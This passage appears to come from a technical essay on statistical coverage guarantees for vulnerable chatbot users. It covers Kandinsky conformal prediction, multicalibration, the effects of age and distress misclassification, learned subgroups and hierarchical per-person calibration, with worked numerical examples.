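The correction requires a new calculation for every user. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) avoid this in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* by fitting the quantile regression once, on the calibration set alone, and then comparing each possible response of a new person with the fitted cutoff. They chose the name for Kandinsky's overlapping circles, in contrast to Mondrian's separate rectangles.

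The method's groups can depend on the response as well as on the person, as in Vovk's version of Mondrian prediction. A developer could define a group such as "minors whom the message would move by 20 points or more" and let it overlap with others. The method also accepts groups in which a person's membership is only a probability.

With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, coverage in a group with share π differs from 1−α by at most

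(1/π) × (C√(|G|/n) + |G|/n + max(α, 1−α) × √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)),

where C is an unspecified constant. The difference can go in either direction, so a group may end up below its target. The factor 1/π makes the bound very weak for small groups. Even if only the last term counted, limiting the difference to 5 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 260,000 calibration people for minors (11% of users) and 6.5 billion for people with possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%).

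That is a worst-case bound, and the method needed far fewer cases in the experiments by Bairaktari and colleagues. One task was to detect toxic online comments. The comments were sorted into 16 overlapping groups, based on the demographic attributes they mentioned and whether they were toxic. Kandinsky had the smallest average coverage error once there were more than about 500 calibration comments per group. With 250 per group, calibrating toxic and non-toxic comments separately and ignoring the demographic groups worked better. Another task was to predict incomes in 31 US states, using calibration data from 4,000 people in each. Kandinsky again had the smallest average error, but for every method tested, the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered state grew as the researchers added states.

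Aldirawi and Guo also compared Kandinsky with their own methods in a simulation that scored each prediction set by its distance from the true grade. The limit on the average score was 0.10. With 6,400 cases, Kandinsky's score in the worst-off group was 0.130, while the union's was 0.055. Neither score was close to the limit, but the union's was below it, which is the safer error in an approval rule.

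| Method | Coverage in each named group | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One cell per combination | At least 95%, in every combination too | Infinite intervals in any cell with fewer than 19 people |
| Widest interval | At least 95% | Unnecessarily wide intervals where groups overlap |
| Regression including the new person | At least 95%, and close to it in large groups | A new calculation for every user |
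| Kandinsky, fitted once | Close to 95% in large groups, possibly below | No useful guarantee for small groups |

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration corrects the predictor itself, while all the methods above adjust only the interval around its predictions. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* as a way to stop algorithms from discriminating against parts of the population that training had neglected.

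Multicalibration applies to predictors that output probabilities, such as the chance that somebody will repay a loan. Here it could be the chance that a message will move a person past the tolerance τ. A predictor is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 10% chance, about 10% are moved that far. Multicalibration requires this within every group of a chosen family. For each group S and each predicted value v, the true average among members of S with prediction v must be within ε of v. The formal definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because some combinations of group and value contain too few people to check.

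The algorithm that achieves this repeats one operation, which Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) call a patch in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*:

1. Look for a group and a predicted value at which the true average differs from the prediction by more than ε.
2. Change the prediction for those people to their true average.
3. Start again, and stop when there are no such gaps left.

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, and the named groups are minors, distressed users and everyone. The predictor starts by assigning every user a 10% chance of being moved past the tolerance.

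| Users | Number | True rate | Start | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm adults | 750 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Calm minors | 150 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Distressed adults | 50 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Distressed minors | 50 | 80% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 80% |

The 100 distressed users have a true average of 50%, so patch 1 raises their prediction from 10% to 50%. The only minors with a prediction of 50% are now the 50 distressed minors. Their true rate is 80%, so patch 2 raises their prediction to 80%. The only distressed users still at 50% are then the distressed adults, whose true rate is 20%, so patch 3 lowers their prediction to 20%.

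Each patch lowers the predictor's mean squared error by the share of people it affects times the square of the gap. Patch 1 lowers it by 0.10 × 0.40² = 0.016. The error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop. Because every patch reduces the error, multicalibration doesn't make a predictor less accurate overall, unlike many other fairness requirements.

In practice, a developer has to estimate the true averages from a sample of people. If the developer searches the same sample for gaps many times, some of the gaps found will be due to chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by borrowing techniques from differential privacy, which studies how to answer questions about a data set without revealing much about any one person in it.

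In the example, the algorithm found the distressed minors, whom nobody had named as a group, only because patch 1 happened to give them a prediction that no other minors shared. Now suppose there are 150 calm minors and 150 distressed adults, both with a true rate of 4%, and 50 distressed minors with a true rate of 28%. Minors average (6 + 14)/200 = 10%, and so do distressed users. If the average for everyone is 10% too, a predictor that gives every user 10% is perfectly multicalibrated, and the algorithm has nothing to patch, even though the distressed minors' true rate is almost three times the prediction.

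### From averages to intervals

Jung and colleagues get prediction intervals by applying the same procedure to cutoffs. The algorithm looks for a group and a cutoff value at which the miss rate isn't 5%, then shifts the cutoff for those people until it is. Each shift lowers the pinball loss, which replaces the squared error. The proof requires that prediction errors don't cluster at particular values, which the developer can ensure by adding a little random noise to them.

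The result is multivalid coverage, which means the interval is right for 95% of people in each named group at each cutoff value. This is stronger than group-conditional coverage. Suppose half of all minors get a cutoff of 20 points, which gives narrow intervals with 90% coverage, and the other half get a cutoff of 60, which gives wide intervals with 100% coverage. Minors then have 95% coverage on average, but a multivalid method would have to correct both halves. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) explains that the extra condition stops a method from reaching its target by mixing cutoffs with very different coverage.

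The approval rule mostly approves messages with narrow intervals, so marginal coverage doesn't keep harmful messages to 5% of those approved. Multivalid coverage can, if the developer chooses the groups well. At a cutoff of v, the rule approves a message exactly when the predicted shift is below τ − v. Suppose the developer uses a few fixed cutoffs and, for each one, defines the group "minors with a predicted shift below τ − v". The intervals are then right for 95% of approved messages to minors at each cutoff, and so overall, which means that at most 5% of those messages would be harmful. In practice the guarantee is approximate, and it requires enough calibration data for every combination of group and cutoff.

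Jung and colleagues tested their methods on census data from the ten largest US states, with overlapping groups defined by race and gender. Coverage in each group was significantly closer to the target than with a single cutoff or the widest-interval method, and calibration took a few seconds on tens of thousands of people. But race and gender groups in census data are large, so these results don't show how well the methods work for groups as small as people in crisis.

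### How much data multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of people needed to keep the error within ε is of order ε⁻³, apart from logarithmic factors, if the number of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε. No method can do better in the worst case. The original algorithm needed about ε⁻⁷ by the same measure. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirement falls from 100 trillion people to a million.

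A rough calculation gives the exponent by balancing rounding error against sampling error. Suppose a predictor rounds its outputs to m different values, which causes an error of up to about 1/m. If n people are spread evenly over the values, n/m people share each one, and their average is off by about √(m/n) by chance. The total error is smallest when m is about n^(1/3), which makes both errors about n^(−1/3). Reducing the error to ε therefore takes about ε⁻³ people.

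Ordinary calibration needs only about ε⁻² samples, because a predictor can give everyone the population average, which requires estimating only one number. The lower-bound proof constructs a family of groups for which such shortcuts fail.

With a fixed number of groups, a sample size proportional to ε⁻² is enough for multicalibration too. The developer can estimate a separate average for each of the 2^|G| combinations of group membership, which takes about 2^|G| × ε⁻² people. At ε = 0.01, that is 80,000 people for three groups and 10 million for ten. With seven or more groups, the ε⁻³ method needs fewer people.

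The ε⁻³ rate also applies to quantiles, such as the cutoffs of prediction intervals, if the errors don't cluster tightly around any value. A developer might want to know how large the misses are, such as the average shift among the 5% of people whose beliefs shift most. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) proves that predicting a quantile together with the average beyond it takes about ε⁻⁴ people. At ε = 0.01, that would be 100 million people instead of a million.

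The results are similar when the developer can't draw a random sample and has to update the predictor as users arrive, with no assumption about who comes next. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that after T predictions, the total error is at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case. The average error per prediction is then about T^(−1/3), so an average of 0.01 again takes about a million predictions. Three groups that don't overlap are enough to cause this if membership can depend on the prediction, as it does for the group of approved messages. If the groups depend only on the user and their number |G| is fixed, online multicalibration is no harder than ordinary online calibration, apart from a factor of up to 2^|G|.

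Ramalingam and colleagues study an online method that raises the cutoff for all of a person's groups after a miss and lowers it after a success. At 95% coverage, one miss raises the cutoff as much as 19 successes lower it. The method would suit a service whose users change from month to month, but it needs feedback after each message on whether the interval was right. That feedback is never available for belief shifts, because nobody observes the true shift.

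### An error of 0.01 in a very small group

The error ε is averaged over the whole population, so these sample sizes, though they look manageable, may not protect small groups. For each group, the formula counts the gap between prediction and truth as zero for everyone outside the group. A group that makes up a share π of the population can therefore have an average gap as large as ε/π among its own members. At ε = 0.01 and π = 0.0007, that limit is more than 14. No probability can be wrong by more than 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit the error for a group that small.

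The table shows how small ε must be to keep the average gap within a group to at most 5 percentage points, and how much data that would take, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Group | Share | Permitted gap at ε = 0.01 | ε for a 5-point gap | ε⁻² | ε⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 11% | 9 points | 0.0055 | 33,000 | 6 million |
| Users with indicators of suicidal planning | 0.15% | No limit | 0.000075 | 178 million | 2.4 trillion |
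| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | No limit | 0.000035 | 816 million | 23 trillion |

The general theorems would require this much data, but a developer who cares about one rare group needs much less. Estimating a single average to within 5 points takes about 400 members of the group. For a 0.07% group, that means about 570,000 randomly chosen users, or 400 people if the developer can recruit from the group directly. The theorems require more data because they limit the error for every group in the family by the same ε, and the smallest group requires a tiny ε.

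Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only groups above a minimum size. In their simplest bound, the number of people needed grows with the sixth power of one over that size, so halving the minimum size multiplies the number of people needed by 64. They also give a better bound, but very small groups still require a lot of data.

### What the 15-year-old gets

If the developer names the three groups and has enough data, the intervals are right for 95% of minors, 95% of distressed users and 95% of atypical reasoners. But they may be right for fewer than 95% of people who, like the 15-year-old, belong to all three groups.

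The group guarantees limit misses in an overlap if it makes up a large enough part of one of the groups. As before, the limit is α divided by the overlap's share of that group. If 11% of distressed users are minors, at most 0.05/0.11, or 45%, of distressed minors can have a wrong interval. If 5% of distressed minors are also atypical reasoners, people like the 15-year-old make up only 0.55% of distressed users, and the intervals could be wrong for all of them. Lowering α to 1% for every group would reduce the limit for distressed minors to 9%, but the intervals could still be wrong for everyone in the three-way overlap.

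The regression methods give the 15-year-old their own cutoff, 65 points in the earlier example. That number rests on the assumption that the effects of being young, distressed and unusual simply add up. If distress affects teenagers much more than adults, the right cutoff could be far higher, and the coverage figures for the three groups might not show it.

A developer can protect an overlap by naming it as an additional group. Naming many groups requires little extra data in multicalibration, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 63 million groups defined by a combination of four features, and the natural logarithm of 63 million is only 18. Computing time is a bigger problem, since the basic algorithm has to check every group. For complex collections of groups, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that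 finding groups with miscalibrated predictions is as hard as a well-known difficult problem in machine learning.

However, an overlap can contain very few people even when it is named as a group. Suppose minors make up 11% of users, distressed users 0.15% and atypical reasoners 5%, and the three traits are independent. Then about 8 users in a million are in all three groups. Finding 19 of them by random sampling would take about 2.3 million people, and a multicalibration error of 0.01 gives no guarantee for a group that small.

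Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue for judging a predictor only on groups that someone could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand. An auditor who has seen the outcomes can always pick out a set of people for whom the predictions were bad, and some of these sets will arise by chance. This standard is sensible for judging whether a lender was careless, but less suitable for deciding whether a chatbot is safe, because a message can harm a distressed teenager even if nobody could have identified their group in advance.

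## What if nobody knows who is vulnerable?

A group guarantee covers the people the system assigns to the group. If a chatbot mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the 15-year-old gets the adults' interval, and the guarantee for minors doesn't help them. The methods for groups assume that the developer can tell which users are minors, in distress or unusual in their reasoning, but the developer has to estimate this, and some estimates will be wrong.

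### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses the account's age, the times of day when its owner is usually active, usage patterns over time and the age the user gave. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. When the model isn't confident, ChatGPT applies the protections for teenagers. An account's classification can change.

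The label has mattered more since August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a separate version of the chatbot for minors. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. OpenAI gives it to every user it can detect is under 18, but other minors get the adult version.

The Decoder, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times misidentified about 12% of minors as adults. With 100 million under-18 users a week, that would be about 12 million people. The help page says age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate, and no newer figure seems to be public. The system may have improved since, but the 12% could also be too low, because minors who lie about their age are probably the hardest to detect and to include in a test.

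The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adults stuck in the teenage version but doesn't estimate how many. They can get out by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

This correction works only for adults who are wrongly classed as minors, because a 15-year-old classed as an adult may be happy with the mistake and not report it. OpenAI also stops predicting the age of anyone who has passed the check, so a minor who passed it with an older sibling's help would probably stay in the adult class.

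### What wrong labels do to the guarantee

Suppose 10% of users are minors, and the system classes 12% of minors as adults and 5% of adults as minors. (The 5% is invented.) The developer calibrates separately for each predicted class, and each has exactly 95% coverage. For 100,000 users, the numbers are:

| Predicted class | True minors | True adults | Total | Wrong intervals (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
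| Minor | 8,800 | 4,500 | 13,300 | 665 |
| Adult | 1,200 | 85,500 | 86,700 | 4,335 |

The guarantee doesn't determine who gets the wrong intervals within a class. In the worst case:

1. All 665 wrong intervals in the predicted-minor class go to true minors.
2. The predicted-adult class has 4,335 wrong intervals, more than enough for all 1,200 of its minors to get one.
3. In total, 665 + 1,200 = 1,865 of the 10,000 minors have a wrong interval, or 18.65%.

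True minors therefore have only about 81.4% coverage. An auditor who checked the two predicted classes would find 95% in both.

The 81.4% is still much better than the 50% that a marginal guarantee alone would allow for a group of this size.

As long as the predicted-adult class has enough wrong intervals for all its minors, the worst-case miss rate is

m + α × (people classed as minors)/(true minors),

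where m is the share of minors whom the system classes as adults. Here that is 0.12 + 0.05 × 1.33. Most of the problem comes from m, so removing the errors about adults helps little. The table shows how the bound changes if the developer learns or changes one thing at a time.

| What the developer knows or changes | Worst-case coverage for true minors |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 81.4% |
| The system classes no adults as minors | 83.6% |
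| α is 1% in the predicted-minor class | 86.7% |
| At least half of the minors classed as adults have a right interval | 87.4% |
| The system classes only 3% of minors as adults | 89.9% |
| Within each predicted class, misses are unrelated to true age | 95% |

Lowering α for the predicted adults doesn't help at first. Every minor in that class could still get a wrong interval until α falls below 1,200/86,700, or about 1.4%.

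The last row may be close to the truth, because a 17-year-old whose account looks like an adult's may also respond like an adult. To find out, the developer would have to recruit minors with verified ages, run the age predictor on their accounts and measure the interval's errors for those misclassified as adults. At a 12% error rate, about 160 verified minors would include 19 misclassified as adults on average, and about 490 would include 59, the number needed for 95% confidence in 95% coverage. If those minors needed a wider interval, the developer would have to give it to everyone in the predicted-adult class, because it can't tell which of them are minors.

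### Errors in detecting distress

Unlike age, distress has no true value that a document can confirm, and there is even less evidence about how often systems miss it. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent's, talked for 15 minutes about cutting herself. On another account, a tester wrote about needing a plan to end it during a 30-minute conversation. Neither conversation set off an alert to the parent, nor did conversations of up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder.

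These individual cases prove that the alerts can fail when a user is explicit, but not how often they fail. They also don't show whether the detector missed the distress, or detected it but the rule for alerting parents required something more.

The hand checks by Moore, Anthis and colleagues measured false alarms, but not how many suicidal messages the labels missed. The rate of missed cases matters most for the bound, and it takes a lot of work to measure. The earlier detector finds 240 of the 300 people with psychosis or mania among a million users and wrongly flags 460 others. A clinician would have to review about 16,700 unflagged users, on average, to find one of the 60 people it missed.

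If coverage is 95% in both the flagged and unflagged groups, 35 of the 700 flagged people have a wrong interval. In the worst case, all 35 are among the 240 flagged people who do have psychosis or mania, and the 60 people with these conditions whom the detector missed have wrong intervals too. Then 95 of the 300 people with psychosis or mania have wrong intervals, which is 68% coverage. With only a marginal guarantee, it could be 0%, so even a mediocre detector is worth having.

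### Probabilities instead of labels

Kandinsky conformal prediction, the regression method for overlapping groups, also works when group membership is uncertain. Each person gets a probability of being a minor, and the regression counts them as that fraction of a minor, so ten people who each have a 30% probability count as three minors in total.

The regression can give real minors 95% coverage even if nobody knows which users are minors. If each user's probability of being a minor is accurate, adding up these probabilities for everyone whose interval is wrong gives the expected number of minors with a wrong interval. The regression sets the cutoffs so that this total is about 5% of the expected number of minors.

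Accuracy is a demanding condition here. In their proof, Bairaktari and colleagues assume that the developer knows the exact probabilities and that these account for everything that determines whether the interval misses, including the person's response.

The example with 100,000 users shows why the response matters. Someone in the predicted-adult class has a 1.4% chance of being a minor. A developer who applied that figure to everyone in the class would expect 60 of the class's 4,335 wrong intervals to belong to minors, but in the worst case 1,200 do. In that case, a person with a wrong interval has a 28% chance (1,200/4,335) of being a minor, and a person with a right one has zero chance. To estimate these probabilities, the developer needs a sample of people whose ages and responses are both known.

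Errors in these probabilities matter more for smaller groups. Leaving sampling error aside, if the probabilities are off by an average of e, coverage in a group with share π can fall short by up to (1−α) × e/π. If minors have a 10% share, an average error of one percentage point could lower their coverage by 9.5 points. For a group with a 0.07% share, an average error of 0.007 percentage points could lower coverage by the same amount.

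In their income experiment, Bairaktari and colleagues hid the state each test person lived in, so the method had to rely on a classifier's estimates of how likely the person was to live in each state. The classifier was trained on 10,000 people per state. One version of it used all of a person's features and their income, and the other used only the income and the predictor's output. The second version came slightly closer to the coverage target, because a classifier with fewer inputs is easier to train, but its intervals grew wider as the researchers added states. With 31 equally sampled states, each made up about 3% of the data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for groups as rare as users in crisis.

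### Letting the method find the groups

Another approach is to search for people for whom the intervals work badly, without deciding in advance who they are. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called FaReG. A neural network compresses each person's features into a short list of numbers and learns which people form a group, of at least a minimum size, with unusually low coverage. The method then draws many versions of this group at random, calibrates on each, and gives a new person the union of the resulting prediction sets and the ordinary prediction set.

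The network can find groups that no single feature identifies. In one simulation of psychiatric diagnosis, the researchers made diagnoses harder to predict for boys and young men and for middle-aged and elderly women. Neither sex nor age alone identifies these people. The table compares FaReG with the regression method of Gibbs and colleagues and with AFCP, an earlier method that automatically selected two sensitive attributes in this simulation. The target coverage was 90%.

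| Data | Compared with | Coverage in the hard group | With FaReG | Change in average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated diagnoses, hard group set by sex and age | AFCP | 84.9% | 90.1% | 2.68 to 2.74 |
| US incomes in four brackets | AFCP | 83.9% | 89.8% | 3.17 to 3.31 |
| Simulated diagnoses, hard group set by two yes-or-no attributes | Gibbs and colleagues | 81.9% | 90.4% | 2.53 to 2.76 |

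These are good results for a small increase in set size, but the researchers created the problem themselves by making the hard group's answers noisier. The formal guarantee also covers only the groups that the method selects, so if the network selects night-shift workers, the guarantee does not extend to minors as a group. The proof assumes that the search finds the right groups.

Small groups are again the main difficulty. The minimum group size was 30% of the data in the main simulation and 10% in an experiment on nursery-school applications. Xu and colleagues show that the error in a group's measured coverage depends on the number of people in it. Searching for a group that makes up 0.07% of the data as reliably as one that makes up 30% would therefore take about 430 times as much data, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

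*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns three to six typical patterns of prediction error and describes each person as a mixture of them, so it doesn't need boundaries between groups. The mixture gives each person their own expected distribution of errors. The method converts each error into a percentile of that person's distribution, then runs ordinary split conformal prediction on the percentiles. An error of 20 points might be at the 99th percentile for a predictable person and at the 60th for an unpredictable one.

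The next table shows the average distance between a subgroup's coverage and the 90% target, in percentage points.

| Data | Single cutoff | FaReG | Stochastic grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated heart diagnoses | 14.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Nursery-school applications | 20.4 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| Hospital records | 27.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Breast tissue images | 15.7 | 7.4 | 6.2 |

Stochastic grouping also produced smaller prediction sets than the single cutoff on all four data sets. However, at least one of the baselines is faulty. With 500 nursery-school applications, the single cutoff covered only 48% of cases on average against a target of 90%, which random splits of one data set can't produce. Either the implementation has a bug or the researchers altered the two sets of cases differently, so the improvement on that data set may be exaggerated.

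The method guarantees coverage of 1 − α only marginally, that is, on average over the whole population. For a subgroup G, it guarantees at least 1 − α − Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between the distribution of percentiles in G and in the whole population. If the learned distributions were perfect, Δ would be zero for every subgroup. The developer can't know how large Δ is for minors without data from people known to be minors, so it couldn't cite this method alone as protection for them in a safety case.

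### When a user's state changes mid-conversation

A person's age changes slowly enough for a system to estimate it from weeks of use. Distress can begin in the middle of a conversation, and a detector needs some messages before it can recognize it. Suppose a crisis lasts for 40 messages and the detector raises a flag after 10. Although the detector found the crisis, the system handled a quarter of the crisis messages as ordinary ones (m = 0.25). With no false alarms, worst-case coverage for crisis messages is then about 71%. If the flag stays on for 30 calm messages after the crisis, the bound falls to 67.5%, because the flagged class then contains more wrong intervals, all of which could fall on crisis messages.

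The message itself may cause the distress, so a faster detector can't solve the whole problem. A user who is calm when the approval rule runs belongs in the calm group by any test of their current state, even if the next message will frighten them badly. A group defined by the response, such as "people whom the message would distress", would include this user, but calibrating for that group requires data from people whom messages did distress.

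### The privacy cost of better labels

In the age example, minors' worst-case coverage falls by 0.95 points for each extra percentage point of minors the system mistakes for adults. This gives developers a reason to use every available signal, including what people talk about.

Checking labels requires even more personal information. OpenAI says Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. One user quoted by TechRadar would still rather cancel the subscription than send a selfie.

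Refusals to verify age also affect the guarantee. Adults who verify leave the predicted-minor class while those who refuse stay, so the class gradually stops resembling the people the developer calibrated on. The developer would have to recalibrate as the mix changes.

Predicting distress does more harm to privacy, and a user wrongly flagged as psychotic can't send a photo to disprove it. In the psychosis example, most flagged users would have a false inference about their mental health attached to their account. Alerting a parent also shares the inference, and a teenager who has been through one false alarm may tell the chatbot less next time, which would make real distress harder to detect.

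The technical methods reduce the need for sensitive information to different degrees. Kandinsky prediction still needs an estimate of how likely each user is to be a minor or in distress, though the developer doesn't have to store it. Stochastic grouping doesn't use sensitive attributes as inputs, and its developers used them only to measure the results. That measurement still requires some people whose true age or condition is known. A developer could ask volunteers instead of collecting this information from everyone, but teenagers who volunteer with a parent's consent may differ from those who lie about their age to get the adult version.

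## Can a guarantee be built from one person's own responses?

A user who takes every figure of speech literally may have no diagnosis and no recorded feature that distinguishes them from an ordinary adult. A developer is therefore unlikely to identify them using either named or learned groups. But if this user has talked to the chatbot hundreds of times, the developer could calibrate on those conversations instead of on other people's.

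### What "95% for this person" could mean

The interval for a single message is either right or wrong, so a figure of 95% only makes sense as an average over some set of cases. Each message to each person belongs to many such sets, and philosophers call the problem of choosing one the reference class problem. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, illustrates it with Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be how often he fails exams in general, how often other students fail statistics, or how often he would fail statistics over many attempts. These rates usually differ, and each is a reasonable answer for someone who knows nothing else.

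Suppose an AI's prediction intervals are wrong for 30% of the messages sent to a literal-minded user, and for 2% of the people who read one particular message. When this user is about to receive this message, the chance that the interval is wrong could be 30%, 2% or something else. Sending the user the message many times and measuring the error rate might settle it, but only the first delivery would show how they respond to a message they haven't read before.

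Describing the person in more detail doesn't lead to one true answer either. Dawid finds little evidence that the rate stabilizes as the description gets more detailed, and eventually the description fits only that person. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability, even for a roll of the dice, depends on someone's choice of what to include in the description.

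Dawid suggests judging forecasts by their record. If two forecasters use the same information, and both are calibrated on every subset of cases that can be defined using that information, their forecasts must converge as the number of cases goes to infinity. Because this holds only in the limit, a forecaster could assign absurd risks to any finite number of people and still pass the test.

### When two predictors disagree about someone

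With finite data, disagreements between predictors can still be used to correct them. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that two predictors that disagree about many people can't both be right, and that the disagreement identifies a group on which to test them.

Suppose two predictors, A and B, estimate the chance that a message will move a user past the tolerance, and their estimates differ by more than 10 percentage points for 4% of users. These users form two groups, those for whom A gives the higher estimate and those for whom B does, and at least one group must contain 2% of users or more. Suppose the group with higher estimates from A contains 3% of users, and that A's estimates for it average 30% while B's average 10%. The developer measures the outcomes and finds that the message moves 26% of this group past the tolerance. B's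 estimates are then 16 points too low on average, and A's are 4 points too high. Adding 16 points to B's estimates for the group lowers B's mean squared error, by the same arithmetic as a patch in multicalibration.

The developer repeats this until the predictors give nearly the same predictions for almost everyone. The process must eventually stop, for the same reason that multicalibration does. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how detailed the descriptions of people are.

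The result is agreement, but not necessarily truth. Roth and colleagues give the example of rain that falls on half of all days. We can't tell from the outcomes alone whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or God chose the rainy days in advance. Similarly, a rate of 26% among 300 users could mean that each has a 26% chance of being moved too far, or that 78 are certain to be and the rest have no chance of it.

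Roth and colleagues also discuss Kasey, a man among the 1% of people for whom the predictors still give different predictions. They suggest giving such people extra human attention or the benefit of the doubt, which is practical because there are so few of them. An approval rule could do this by blocking any message that either predictor rates as too risky. This would help a literal-minded user if the predictors gave different predictions for them. But if both predictors were trained on ordinary readers' responses, they may make the same wrong prediction about this user.

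### A calibration set of one person

The most direct way to use a person's past responses is to treat them as the whole calibration set. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) distinguishes predicting a new person's response, which requires other people's data, from predicting the next response of someone already observed. In the second case, conformal prediction on that person's data alone is valid.

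For a 95% interval, the developer needs the predictor's errors on 19 of the user's earlier responses. With 39 earlier responses, the developer doesn't need a predictor, because the interval can run from the smallest response to the largest, and the next response falls inside it with probability 38/40.

A guarantee built from one person's own responses holds for that individual, however strange their reasoning is. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule it out, because the same person responds repeatedly. But it assumes that the person's responses were equally likely to come in any order, so the person must not be learning, tiring or falling ill.

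As with any calibration set of 19, about 13.5% of users would have true coverage below 90% by chance. But if the assumption holds, these users are a random selection, whereas a cutoff based on everyone's errors gives low coverage to the same kinds of people every time.

### Why a thousand responses can count as five

Most users won't have 19 suitable responses, so the developer will want to combine different users' histories. Statisticians use the term "hierarchical" for data with many responses from each of many people. Pooling all the responses and treating them as independent doesn't work, for two reasons.

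One person's responses resemble each other, which can lower coverage for new people. In an extreme case, five people give 200 responses each, and the predictor makes the same error every time for any one person. The 1,000 responses then contain no more information than one response from each person would. With a 95% target, split conformal prediction uses the 951st smallest error, which belongs to the least predictable of the five. A sixth person is less predictable than all of them with probability 1/6, so coverage for new people is only 83%.

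The second is that heavy users dominate the pool. Suppose 10 heavy users give 91 responses each and 90 light users give one each, again 1,000 in total. If every heavy user's errors are smaller than any light user's, a threshold set at the 951st smallest error covers all the heavy users' responses but only 41 of the 90 light users' responses. Average coverage for a new person from the same population is then about 51%.

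The simplest of Dunn and colleagues' solutions is to draw one response at random from each person, but this discards most of the data. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the responses and give each person the same total weight. With K calibration people, each person's responses equally share a weight of 1/(K+1), and the remaining 1/(K+1) goes to an infinite error that stands for the new person. The cutoff is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 95%.

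In the example with heavy users, this cutoff is large enough for 86 of the 90 light users, and coverage rises to about 96%. With only five people, the interval is correctly infinite, because a finite 95% interval needs at least 19 people, no matter how many responses each of them gives.

### Limiting how many people do badly

Hierarchical conformal prediction, as Lee and colleagues call this method, guarantees only marginal coverage for a new person. But repeated responses also contain information about how the misses are distributed. If 5% of all intervals are wrong, everyone's intervals could be wrong 5% of the time, or 5% of people could always get a wrong interval. These two situations look the same with one response per person, but can be distinguished with two. Both of a person's intervals would be wrong for only 0.05², or 0.25%, of people in the first situation, compared with 5% in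 the second.

Lee and colleagues use this to get a stronger guarantee, which they call second-moment coverage. It requires the average of the squared miss rates to be at most α²:

1. Take calibration people with at least two responses each.
2. For each person, record the smaller of the two errors. A cutoff below this number would miss both responses. (People with more than two responses contribute all their pairs, with the weight divided among them.)
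3. Set the cutoff so that at most a share α² of people have both responses missed, counting the new person as one of them.

Bounding the average squared miss rate limits the share of people with high miss rates more tightly than bounding the plain average does. By Markov's inequality, the share of people whose miss rate is at least c times α is at most 1/c², compared with 1/c for the plain average. The table shows both limits for α = 0.05, along with those from a third-moment version.

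| Personal miss rate | Marginal | Second moment | Third moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 50% of people | 25% | 12.5% |
| 20% or more | 25% | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| 50% or more | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |

So the share of people who could have a wrong interval at least half the time falls from 10% to 1%. But the developer now needs at least 399 people with two responses each to get a finite interval, because with K people, 1/(K+1) must be no larger than 0.0025. The third-moment version needs at least 7,999 people with three responses each. Lee and colleagues consider moments above the second impractical unless the number of people is very large.

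A developer could get the second-moment bound without repeated responses by using ordinary 99.75% intervals, since a squared miss rate is never larger than the miss rate. But using pairs widens the intervals only if the misses are concentrated. In simulations with a permitted miss rate of 20%, the method using pairs missed 19.8% of the time when everyone was equally hard to predict, but only 10.1% when some responses were five times as widely spread as others, because it had to widen the intervals. Dividing each error by an estimate of the spread removed almost all of this extra width.

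The method requires the two responses to be independent draws for the same features. In persuasion, those features include the message, and a person's second response to the same message isn't independent of the first. The argument about pairs also works if the two messages differ but are drawn independently from the same pool. It then limits each person's average miss rate over that pool. But the first message must not change how the person responds to the second, and this condition is hard to meet when a chatbot is trying to change people's minds.

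The guarantee also applies only to the kinds of people who give at least two responses. If a frightening first conversation makes some users leave, the method can't measure how badly it predicted their responses.

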